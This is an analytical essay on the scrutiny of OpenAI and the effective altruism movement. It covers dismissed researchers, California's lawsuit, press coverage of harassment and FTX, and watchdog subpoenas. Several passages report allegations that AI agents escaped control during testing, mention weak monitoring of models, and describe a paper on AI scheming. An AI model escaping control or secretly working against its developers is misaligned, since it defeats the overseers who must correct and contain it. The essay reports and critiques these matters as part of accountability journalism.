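Many people in technology routinely use disappearing messages, and Sutskever had used disappearing email for his memo about Altman, so the researchers' use of the setting does not show what their messages contained. Still, a company that finds its staff exchanging such messages with an outside investigator will naturally wonder what they are hiding, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. The setting is therefore a poor choice for anyone whose job involves discussing sensitive work with outsiders.

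Korbak's defence is incomplete in a similar way. He could have had a duty to talk to METR and still have told it something he had no permission to share, since OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed the company to withhold information. But a company that wanted to restrict its evaluators could also do so by enforcing a broad confidentiality rule against the employees who help them. Both explanations are consistent with what the two sides have said. Deciding between them would require knowing which rule each researcher broke, what they disclosed, and whether a manager had approved the disclosure.

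Wang's case is the most puzzling, because opening an email by mistake and reporting it is hard to describe as sharing information. OpenAI may have other evidence against her, or it may have treated three unrelated matters as one. OpenAI's statements do not give separate grounds for each person.

An outsider could settle much of this without making the secrets public. OpenAI's board could ask a lawyer whom both sides accept to read the investigation's file, interview the three, and publish a conclusion on each. Such a review achieves little if the company publishes only a few paragraphs about it, as OpenAI did after WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal. Even a summary that short would answer more here, though, because it would cover three specific cases rather than a whole boardroom crisis.

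### Why the law offers them little

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quoted, said he would withhold judgement on the dismissals until he knew more. But he was not aware of any law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. Californian law, including SB 53's ban on retaliation, protects reports made to the authorities or within the company.

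Casar and others have called the researchers whistleblowers, but the researchers deny having disclosed anything they shouldn't have and say they lost their jobs for doing authorised work. A whistleblower law protects someone who made a report, so it is unlikely to protect them unless they had also raised concerns internally and can link their dismissals to those concerns. Otherwise, an employer in California can dismiss most people for almost any reason that isn't illegal. None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026.

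The gap matters for evaluators too. METR thanked the OpenAI staff who had answered its questions and collected data during a very busy period, and said that talking to researchers had helped its investigation. If those researchers now think that saying too much could end their careers, they will be more guarded or consult a lawyer first. The next team to visit OpenAI could then understand fewer of the transcripts it receives, even if it receives as many as METR did. OpenAI could easily reduce this danger by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits. Evaluators could make these commitments a condition of their visit.

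### Twenty members of Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Their 11 sets of questions, which they wanted answered by 13 November, covered what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

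In the most serious passage, the lawmakers cited the New York Times and wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

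METR's agreement had excluded this from its investigation. If the account is accurate, staff raised their concerns internally, executives heard them and decided against them, and the outsiders who came in afterwards had no mandate to ask about it. Journalists and members of Congress had to ask instead, and the members could not compel an answer because their party was in the minority and so controlled no committee that could issue a subpoena.

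The same day, OpenAI announced that, in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitoring system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but people who know how an attack unfolded can easily build a system that would have caught it. A fairer test would use incidents that an evaluator had chosen and the designers had never seen.

### California's complaint

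Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, can compel answers, and he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. The Federal Trade Commission was then also opening an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI and the foundation that controls it under two general laws, one against unfair and misleading business practices and one that lets officials stop a public nuisance. He is seeking a court order and civil penalties.

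In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

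These are one side's claims, made on "information and belief", and OpenAI has yet to test them at trial. Nobody can compare the figure of 80 with another company's record until "loss of control" is defined, since it could mean anything from a blocked attempt to a real intrusion. The allegation about culture is even harder to prove. A record of the two employees' warnings and the executives' replies would be much better evidence for it than the accident itself. Bonta mainly uses "culture" to mean a willingness to take risks with testing, and the complaint's introduction does not depend on how OpenAI treats its critics.

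If Bonta is right that OpenAI told the public it had strict controls and constant oversight when it did not, the case also shows a weakness in company ratings, because a rater working from published documents would have given OpenAI credit for those assurances.

Bonta also complains that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR, which had no legal powers, had obtained about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had good reasons to give METR more. METR had agreed to let it remove confidential material and could not fine it, while the attorney general had made no such agreement and was gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit. He can, however, ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the rest, including whatever its executives wrote when their staff warned them.

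## Journalists and watchdog groups

Unlike a company's compliance staff or CEA's caseworkers, reporters can interview people from many organisations, promise them anonymity, compare their accounts with one another and with documents, and publish without anyone's consent. Outsiders know about OpenAI's exit contracts because Vox obtained them, and about the early warnings to EA leaders largely because TIME found people who knew of them. But reporters cannot ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over its records, as Bonta can, and they need willing sources and editors who think the story will find readers.

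### TIME's report on harassment

For the February 2023 report that led to Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation, TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it around San Francisco. Many of the women asked TIME not to name them or the men, because a few people and organisations control the movement's best jobs. TIME checked their accounts with others who were involved and with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time.

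The supporting evidence varied from case to case:

| Allegation | Support | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent man nearly twice her age defended "pedophilic relationships" to Sonia Joseph, a 22-year-old student | Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had described the conversation | TIME did not name him and printed no reply |
| Residents of a shared house turned on its female co-leader after she passed on a sexual misconduct complaint against the male co-leader | The woman who had complained agreed, and police confirmed that both women had filed reports | He denied the allegations and said the co-leader was using them to control the house |
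| A mediator told the two women never to go to the police | Both women recalled the mediator dwelling on the man's career | The mediator told TIME that such accounts misrepresented her words |

TIME also obtained a document in which the residents discussed what to do. One of them wrote that 1 to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated a 27 to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". The arithmetic is right for a group of about 31 people, but it gives the chance that at least one person in such a group has ever committed sexual assault. The residents needed to know whether this man had done what two women said he had.

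The house had no formal link to any effective altruist organisation, and only about a third of its residents belonged to the movement, so it is weak evidence about how the charities behave. But it shows what can happen when people live, socialise and look for work in the same circle and nobody has the authority to investigate.

Julia Wise of CEA told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and others much more serious. After publication, she objected on the EA Forum that her team had not had a chance to explain that it had banned some of the accused from CEA's events years earlier, had offered help in other cases and heard nothing back, and had not known about the rest. TIME added a statement from her to the article. The initial omission mattered because one of the article's main claims was that the movement tolerates misconduct,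 but TIME could not easily have discussed each case with CEA without exposing the women.

Other critics accepted the women's accounts but thought, correctly, that TIME had not shown that harassment was more common in effective altruism than elsewhere. Seven accounts can't establish a rate, and neither can Wise's 20 complaints a year, because many people never complain. In the Forum discussion, a woman who had spent seven years in a very male part of the movement said she had never reported anything to CEA because a couple of men controlled the workspace, events and extra funding she needed, and there were so few women in her field that she had no hope of staying anonymous. She did not blame Wise's team, but her comment supports TIME's decision to protect its sources.

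### Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Reporters scrutinised Sam Bankman-Fried much less while he was rich. In August 2022 Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. Admiring profiles described his messy hair, his beanbag and his plan to give his fortune away. One exception was the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine. When Bankman-Fried tried to explain one kind of cryptocurrency investment on a podcast in April 2022, Levine told him that he seemed to be in "the Ponzi business".

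Effective altruists helped create this publicity. Arepo (2022) complained in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that the movement generally avoided the press, yet Bankman-Fried was one of the few members it encouraged to give interviews.

Bankman-Fried also funded journalism. His family's foundation promised $5 million to the investigative newsroom ProPublica and $3.25 million to The Intercept, both for work on pandemics. It also gave a grant to Future Perfect, a section of Vox that covers many of the movement's causes. He invested in Semafor, which still reported after FTX collapsed that CEA's trustees had discussed his ethics in 2018. Nobody has shown that this money bought him favourable coverage. His trading firm, Alameda, had also lent $43 million to the chief executive of The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. This was worse because the loan stayed secret until after FTX failed, so readers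 could not take it into account.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described an Alameda balance sheet it had obtained, which showed that much of the firm's wealth consisted of a token created by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later. The balance sheet did more damage to Bankman-Fried than any profile of him. People had privately warned the movement's leaders about him since 2018, but none of those warnings had included his accounts.

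### Scott Alexander and The New York Times

Many effective altruists already distrusted reporters, partly because of what had happened to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. In 2020 The New York Times planned an article about the blog and intended to print his surname. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that the article was going to be positive and that the newspaper was following its policy on real names.

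Alexander feared for his safety and did not want patients reading his daily thoughts. That June he deleted the blog and posted a protest that 513,000 people read. Ben Pace, who later investigated Nonlinear, and Rob Bensinger, who later called for an inquiry into FTX, helped organise a petition to the paper. Both clearly thought that scrutinising organisations was compatible with respecting a blogger's privacy.

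Alexander eventually left his job and went back to blogging under his real name. In February 2021 the Times published a very critical article by Cade Metz, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". Alexander disputed four of its claims in *Statement on New York Times Article*. His best example concerned Charles Murray, a writer known for his views on race and intelligence. The Times wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, then immediately mentioned Murray's views on race. The passage Alexander quotes from that post is about class, poverty and a guaranteed basic income. It also touches on heredity, so the connection is a little closer than he allowed, but Times readers could easily have thought he was endorsing Murray's views on race, which he had not written about there.

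He believed the Times was punishing him for embarrassing it. His main evidence was that unnamed people "in the know" had warned him to expect this. The paper may instead have become more interested in his critics after a public fight with his admirers.

The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* separates the question of whether the New York Times should have named the Slate Star Codex blogger from whether its article about him was accurate. The Times had a weak case for naming him because, according to Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, it had recently granted anonymity to people in roughly similar situations, though Reason also pointed out that anyone could already find the name through Google. Cade Metz, who reported the article, later agreed to be questioned by a critic, who published an edited transcript under the name ZMD in *My Interview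 With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024).

### CEA's advice on talking to the press

CEA, then a project of the charity later renamed EV, published advice for members contacted by journalists. It told them not to give interviews on the spot, to assume that a reporter might quote anything they said, and to prepare one to three points. It also warned that people understand "off the record" differently. CEA offered to research the journalist, run practice interviews and tell members who else in the movement the journalist had approached.

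Most of this advice is what a university press office would say, and it protects people who have never met a reporter. Someone with a government job may not be allowed to comment at all. CEA also wrote that most journalists are trying to do important work. Some of its readers were less kind, including a commenter who called journalism one of the most dishonest professions in society.

The advice looks more suspect to someone with a complaint. CEA's community health team handled media questions and also received reports of harassment. A woman considering speaking to TIME because she distrusted that team would have found the same people offering to prepare her for the interview. CEA would also have learned which reporters were asking questions and whom they had approached. There is no evidence that the team used this information to discourage a complainant, but CEA could have avoided the suspicion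 by giving the two jobs to different people.

Arepo had heard of an organisation that lost CEA-directed funding partly for being too accommodating to the media, but did not name it. He also described turning an Economist reporter away from a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, on a friend's advice. The reporter wrote the story anyway and noted that no resident was keen to talk. Arepo first blamed CEA's policy, then corrected himself when the friend said she had drawn mostly on her own experience.

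Oliver Habryka replied that avoiding journalists is a healthy norm, like not smoking, and that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years regretted it. Others said their interviews had gone well, and he accepted that he had probably heard more about the bad ones. One commenter half-jokingly proposed flipping a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then comparing the resulting articles. This would be a better test than anecdotes, because an interview that goes badly may still produce a more accurate article than a refusal would have.

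CEA has since become more open to the press. In 2022 it hired a head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, who agreed with much of Arepo's criticism. By 2026 its chief executive was giving interviews about how the movement wanted to present itself.

### Journalism paid for by donors

Some reporters know effective altruism and AI safety very well because people in those circles fund their work. Future Perfect, a section of Vox, is the oldest example. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct*, its response to the TIME report, discloses at the start that its writer is part of the community. Vox articles about Anthropic have disclosed that the foundation of James McClave, an early investor in the company, helps fund Future Perfect.

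Readers can take funding disclosures into account, but they can't see which stories a writer decided not to pursue. Future Perfect published a very damaging exchange with Bankman-Fried and disclosed his grant, but this was days after FTX failed, when he had no more money to give.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, mostly at the start of their careers, to spend several months in established newsrooms. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that TIME had taken four of these fellows and that Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge had also hosted them. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Tarbell's funders. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy that Hashim now edits.

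In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had been making legal demands of nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped to fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a "strict firewall" separated donors from coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting rather than respond to its findings. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology.

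OpenAI's complaint about disclosure was fair. NBC should have mentioned the link from the start, although the link did not make the story false. Tarbell's firewall addresses only part of the objection. It stops a donor from rewriting an article, but a donor who thinks AI is dangerous can still influence the news by paying for more reporters to cover AI. Tani found that fellows had written stories favourable to AI and others critical of Anthropic, which is reassuring. Semafor, his own employer, had taken on a fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks. Tani also asked a media ethics expert about Tarbell, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

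OpenAI also funds journalism. In July 2026 it renewed a $5 million commitment to local news (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026), and in September it announced a programme with two American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026). These projects focus on tools and training, while Tarbell pays people to report on companies such as OpenAI. But an editor who relies on either funder has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

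### The Midas Project and "The OpenAI Files"

Watchdog groups do some of the same work as reporters but also campaign for particular changes. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project to monitor AI companies and was still its only employee in 2025. The group takes no money from those companies or their leaders. Watchdogs also need scrutiny, and a one-person charity has few people to provide it. When Johnston announced the group on the EA Forum, a reader complained that its website did not say who was behind it.

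In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a report of about 50 pages on OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety record. It draws on lawsuits, open letters, press articles and insiders' accounts. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) states that most of this material was already public. A collection like this saves readers from searching through years of coverage, but in a long one they can easily forget that ten articles repeating one source's claim are still one piece of evidence.

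In The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), Johnston called the report an archival project that left readers to draw their own conclusions. *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from his partners at the Tech Oversight Project, went further and said the research showed Altman had repeatedly lied. Johnston's group and the Tech Oversight Project both denied receiving support from Elon Musk or OpenAI's competitors.

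### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI doubted such denials. In August 2025 it used Musk's lawsuit against it to demand documents from several nonprofit critics. One was Encode, which had three full-time staff, had helped draft SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he sat down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man came to Johnston's door in Oklahoma with papers while Johnston was away, and that his roommate messaged him.

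Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine way to find out who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. He said that sheriff's deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that, as far as OpenAI knew, someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also published the text of the demands, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI asked Encode for, among other things:

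- documents about any part Musk had played in founding or funding it
- the name of every funder, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

Kwon had a reasonable case for the first demand, because Encode had chosen to join the litigation. The last demand is very hard to justify, because it mentioned Musk only as an example and so also covered Calvin's private messages to legislators about a bill that California had not yet passed. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely start with broad wording and then negotiate. That may be normal between two large companies, but a charity with three employees has to pay a lawyer before the negotiation starts.

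Kwon's argument was even weaker for the Midas Project, which Johnston said had played no part in Musk's case. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned against the same restructuring that Musk opposed. OpenAI wanted Johnston's documents about the company's governance and investors. He said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring, so former employees who had confided in him would have had good reason to worry.

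Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his own company, though he had opposed the "Right to Warn" letter the year before. He wrote that speaking up might endanger his career, but that the company's conduct did not "seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but did not want the company to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

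Calvin and Johnston both said they had never received money from Musk. Calvin's lawyers objected to the demand for private communications, and he said they never heard back. By October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

### Watchdogs in 2026

After the subpoenas, Johnston's Midas Project continued to criticise OpenAI, and in September 2026 it accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times. To comply with the law, OpenAI had published a framework in May in which it said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed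 the last two under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It might argue that it had assigned the tiers privately, or that the older framework served the same purpose. Johnston did not need a leak or an anonymous source to make this accusation, and anyone can check it by comparing OpenAI's framework with the reports on its models. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and Bonta's lawsuit two months later relied on other laws.

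*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by another group of critics, graded OpenAI on the promises it made to win approval for its restructuring. The report found that OpenAI had met a requirement to add a director who sits only on its foundation's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. With his appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board, while the other nine also sit on the board of the company that the foundation is supposed to control.

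## Do shared beliefs weaken or strengthen scrutiny?

Paul Christiano, one of the two directors who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, knows both the company and its critics well. He used to work at OpenAI and founded the research centre where METR began as a project. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he is also married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These connections could help him ask better questions than a stranger would, or make some questions harder to ask.

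Several critics argue that people who share beliefs, funders and friends examine one another too gently. Defenders of the movement answer that the same beliefs have led people to make great personal sacrifices to speak up.

### Hiring people who agree

Zoe Cremer was still part of the movement when she warned in 2020 about "value-alignment". She took the term from the movement's own documents, which used it often without defining it. *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes her reading of it: "to agree on a fundamental level", on everything from methods and priorities to diet. Her argument runs as follows:

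- Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, and people who agree waste less time arguing.
- Organisations therefore prefer recruits and grantees who already share their outlook.
- People with the same outlook tend to read the same things and overlook the same possibilities.
- Leaders move between organisations and choose people who think as they do, so agreement is greatest at the top.
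- The movement admires intelligence so much that someone puzzled by a leader's decision may fear looking slow, and defer.

Such a group can correct small errors, but not errors that all its members share. Cremer thought minor disputes could even make this problem worse by reassuring members that criticism is working.

Surveys support part of Cremer's argument. In 2019, 81% of the effective altruists surveyed leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers did. Effective altruists are unusually alike in their ethics, but the surveys do not show that they miss more mistakes than other people. Cremer said she was describing tendencies she had noticed over five years, that she did not know how common they were, and that somebody should measure them.

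Cremer and Kemp's paper has a good example of a possible blind spot. Under an early and influential definition of existential risk, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably object, but researchers chosen partly for their enthusiasm about technology might not. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they object to relying on one when nobody knows which moral view is right and the conclusions affect everyone.

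Colleagues need to agree on something. A charity that wants to slow down AI will achieve little if half its staff want to speed it up. Cremer conceded that too much variety can paralyse a group, so the dispute is over how much agreement is useful. That may depend on the job. Caseworkers and researchers need to understand the mission, but a board needs at least a few members who would not lose their friends by voting against the chief executive.

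In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how AI safety reproduces its outlook. They studied web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a student joins a reading group, takes up a career the community recommends, and then follows research on the community's forums. The people who later judge the student's work may be the same people who taught the student what good work looks like.

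*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and proposes rules to make a close-knit community easier to check, such as publishing research materials and red-teaming results. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than, for example, academic economics.

Transformer gives some signs of insularity. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. The article also describes a paper on "scheming", where an AI system secretly works against its developers. The paper warned that a small, overlapping group of authors, already convinced that very powerful AI was near, might read too much into their results. It compared them with the scientists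 who, 50 years earlier, thought they had taught apes language. The comparison is useful, but it weakens the case against effective altruism in particular, because those scientists had no connection to the movement.

People inside the field have noticed the problem too. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's big mistakes, and a summary of the interviews lists insularity among them. This counts in the field's favour, although the interviews cannot reveal a mistake that all 17 people share.

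### When the stakes decide the answer

Someone who discovers wrongdoing at a charity may also believe the charity will save a huge number of lives. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan spoke to ten people connected with troubled groups around LessWrong. Several thought consequentialism was among the riskiest ideas for members to act on. One said, "The issue is that 'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot."

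Expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, can become enormous if future people count. Cremer and Kemp quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than definitely saving a billion lives. They warn that this method can let a vast imagined benefit, however improbable, outweigh almost anything.

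An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a potential whistleblower. An employee learns that a charity's director bullies junior staff and hides it from the board. The employee values putting this right as much as saving 5 lives, a crude comparison that gives the calculation a single unit. The employee also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the scandal would destroy the charity.

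| Lives the employee expects the charity to save | Expected lives lost by speaking | Value of ending the bullying, in lives | What the calculation recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Speak |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5 | Keep quiet |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 5 | Keep quiet |

The bullying and the evidence for it are the same in every row, so the answer depends only on the assumed stakes. With 10 billion lives at stake, the employee should keep quiet even if the chance of destroying the charity is one in a billion. The director may also have supplied the estimate of the stakes.

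But the calculation leaves out what a complaint might uncover. Suppose 100 charities are each expected to save a million lives, and each has an employee with a similar secret. At 99 of them, the director is merely a bully. At the other, the director also silences staff who have found a serious flaw in the charity's work, and unless someone speaks up, the charity will save 500,000 fewer lives.

If all 100 employees speak, they should expect to lose about 100,000 lives, or 1,000 per charity. If they all keep quiet, they should expect to lose 500,000, about five times as many, and they leave the bullying uncorrected everywhere. The ratio would be about the same if each charity were expected to save 10 billion lives, because both losses would grow in proportion. The choice depends little on the number of lives at stake and mostly on how often complaints reveal a serious fault, compared with how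 often exposure wrecks a good project.

With different numbers, silence can still be the better choice. If only one complaint in 1,000 revealed such a flaw, public exposure would lead to the loss of about a million lives for every 500,000 it saved. If an independent board could investigate with a tenth of the risk to the charity, the expected loss would fall to 100,000, and reporting would again save more lives than it lost. The same reasoning can therefore lead an employee with no safe channel to stay silent and an employee with one to report, provided the board acts on the report.

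Many effective altruists would refuse to do this calculation. Brennan suggests "ethical injunctions", rules that people keep even when they have a very good argument for breaking them. Such rules have the advantage of not relying on a frightened or loyal person to estimate probabilities correctly. But the most familiar ones forbid lying and hurting people, and don't specify when someone must expose a colleague.

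There is little direct evidence that belief in high stakes silences people. The closest example is the senior scholars who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper because they feared it would cost their institutions money. Other people who held back usually gave more ordinary reasons, such as fear for their careers or doubt that anyone would act. The lives at stake may have influenced them too, but people who kept quiet for the sake of the mission have little reason to say so afterwards.

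### Secrecy about dangerous information

Researchers who study pandemics may decide not to publish a way to make a virus more infectious. Effective altruists call such a fact an "information hazard", and few people would object to keeping it private. But outsiders cannot see what someone has withheld, so they have to take the insider's word that it was dangerous. A leader could use the same excuse to hide a bad decision or a complaint. Cremer argued that members accepted this explanation too easily because they trusted their leaders. She complained that people assumed the private documents circulating among leaders contained good reasons for the movement's priorities.

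Leverage Research shows how secrecy can protect misconduct. Brennan reports that its small research groups normally kept their work secret even from one another, so the better-run groups could not notice what was going wrong in the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage. But Brennan describes a general culture of secrecy and does not say that Leverage justified it on the grounds that its findings were dangerous.

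Ordinary secrecy accounts for much more of what has come to light, including OpenAI's exit contracts and EV's use of legal privilege. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who examined research before publication. Most of their comments were about how the research would look, not whether it was right. Any company worried about its reputation might do the same, whatever its staff believe about existential risk.

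People could therefore use a false claim of danger to hide misconduct, but there is no well-documented case of anyone in the movement doing so. A complete ban on secrecy would be reckless. A better safeguard is to let someone with no stake in the matter read the withheld material and say whether the reason for withholding it was genuine. METR did something similar when it commented on OpenAI's redactions.

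### Trust among friends

Three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, James Fodor, a longstanding member of the effective altruism movement, argued in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* (2022) that the collapse was part of a pattern. He wrote that many of the movement's organisations began as informal groups of young, like-minded people with large ambitions and little work experience. They socialised together, sometimes dated, and much preferred discussing philosophy to keeping records. In his account, they saw little need for audits, clear reporting lines or rules on conflicts of interest because they trusted one another's intentions.

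His examples included:

- the theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in 2009
- poor record-keeping, rapid turnover of executives and weak board oversight at CEA between 2016 and 2019
- inadequate financial records at 80,000 Hours in 2018
- the harm that people had reported at MIRI, CFAR and Leverage

These failures are very different, and Fodor was looking for failures, so he did not count the organisations that had good records and no scandals. He anticipated two replies, accepting that older organisations had improved and that other movements have similar problems. He had no data on whether effective altruism was worse and did not claim that it was. He still thought the problems needed fixing, which is reasonable, because a charity without proper accounts should get them even if other charities have none.

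A commenter on Fodor's post explained why trust might have worked when the movement was smaller. Warnings about a dishonest member spread quickly when everyone knows everyone, but in a large movement that member can find a different crowd. Others worried that psychopaths might be drawn to such a trusting community. A better comment pointed out that people who aren't psychopaths can also commit abuse, so an organisation's safeguards should work whoever the offender is.

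Known cases support Fodor's argument more than the other arguments that shared beliefs weaken scrutiny. Examples include EV's delay in adopting rules on conflicts of interest and Julia Wise's handling of the complaint about her friend. Trust was not the only cause, since EV had also outgrown its part-time boards. Formal powers are not a complete remedy either. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

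People who don't share effective altruists' beliefs can also be far too trusting. Venture capital funds invested about $2 billion in FTX and missed its poor controls, even though they wanted to make money and employed professionals to examine companies.

### The duty to stay ahead

Workers who object to a dangerous product normally hope that the company will fix it or stop making it. Belief in a race makes stopping seem irresponsible. The reasoning has four steps:

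1. Someone will eventually build any technology that is useful enough.
2. The important choice is therefore who builds it first and how carefully.
3. Careful people should stay ahead of careless ones.
4. An objection that slows down the careful people helps the careless.

A manager who accepts all this can agree with every fact in a complaint and carry on anyway.

Cremer and Kemp criticised the first two steps in 2021. They said influential books on existential risk treated halting a technology as very difficult or impossible without showing why. They also noticed that researchers who would not consider stopping AI were often willing to ban risky experiments in biology. They suspected these researchers treated AI differently because it was central to the future they wanted.

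Transformer describes AI leaders who say they must build safe AI before the "Bad Guys" build something worse. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed argues that the field keeps renewing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear that China will build advanced AI first. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about his colleagues when he left Anthropic.

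The first reply is that the belief may be true, because if one company stops and its competitors don't, the world might get the same technology a few months later from people who worry less. Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed such research. The treaty shows that restraint is possible, but it may be harder with advanced AI because countries would give up much more military and commercial advantage.

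A better reply is that people who believe in an AI race also have a reason to want rules for everyone. The 2026 staff petition on pacing AI development is an example, and it counts against Cremer and Kemp's suspicion, at least for the people who signed. The same belief can therefore lead someone to dismiss an objection or to ask governments to act on it.

It is also hard to separate the effects of believing in a duty to humanity from those of ordinary competition. OpenAI executives reportedly cited the release schedule when staff warned them about monitoring. A phone company's executives might respond the same way to staff concerns about a battery test. The reported exchange does not show whether a sense of duty to humanity influenced the OpenAI decision.

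### Did the movement's ideas contribute to FTX?

Effective altruism's ideas could have made it easier for Sam Bankman-Fried to steal his customers' money even if the movement never told him to. In blog posts around 2012, he defended a strict utilitarianism, in which people should judge each act by the total wellbeing it produces. In a 2020 book, his mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, called him a "take-no-prisoners" utilitarian.

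Someone with those views might use customers' deposits to rescue a struggling trading firm if they expected to return the money unnoticed and donate the later profits. Like the employee in the example above, they would let a large imagined benefit outweigh a wrong that seems small, and ignore what happens if their optimistic estimate turns out to be false.

Bankman-Fried's own comments about his motives are ambiguous. After FTX collapsed, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was not all of it. He might have meant that he had never cared about doing good, or that he cared about results and saw ordinary moral rules as something to recite in public.

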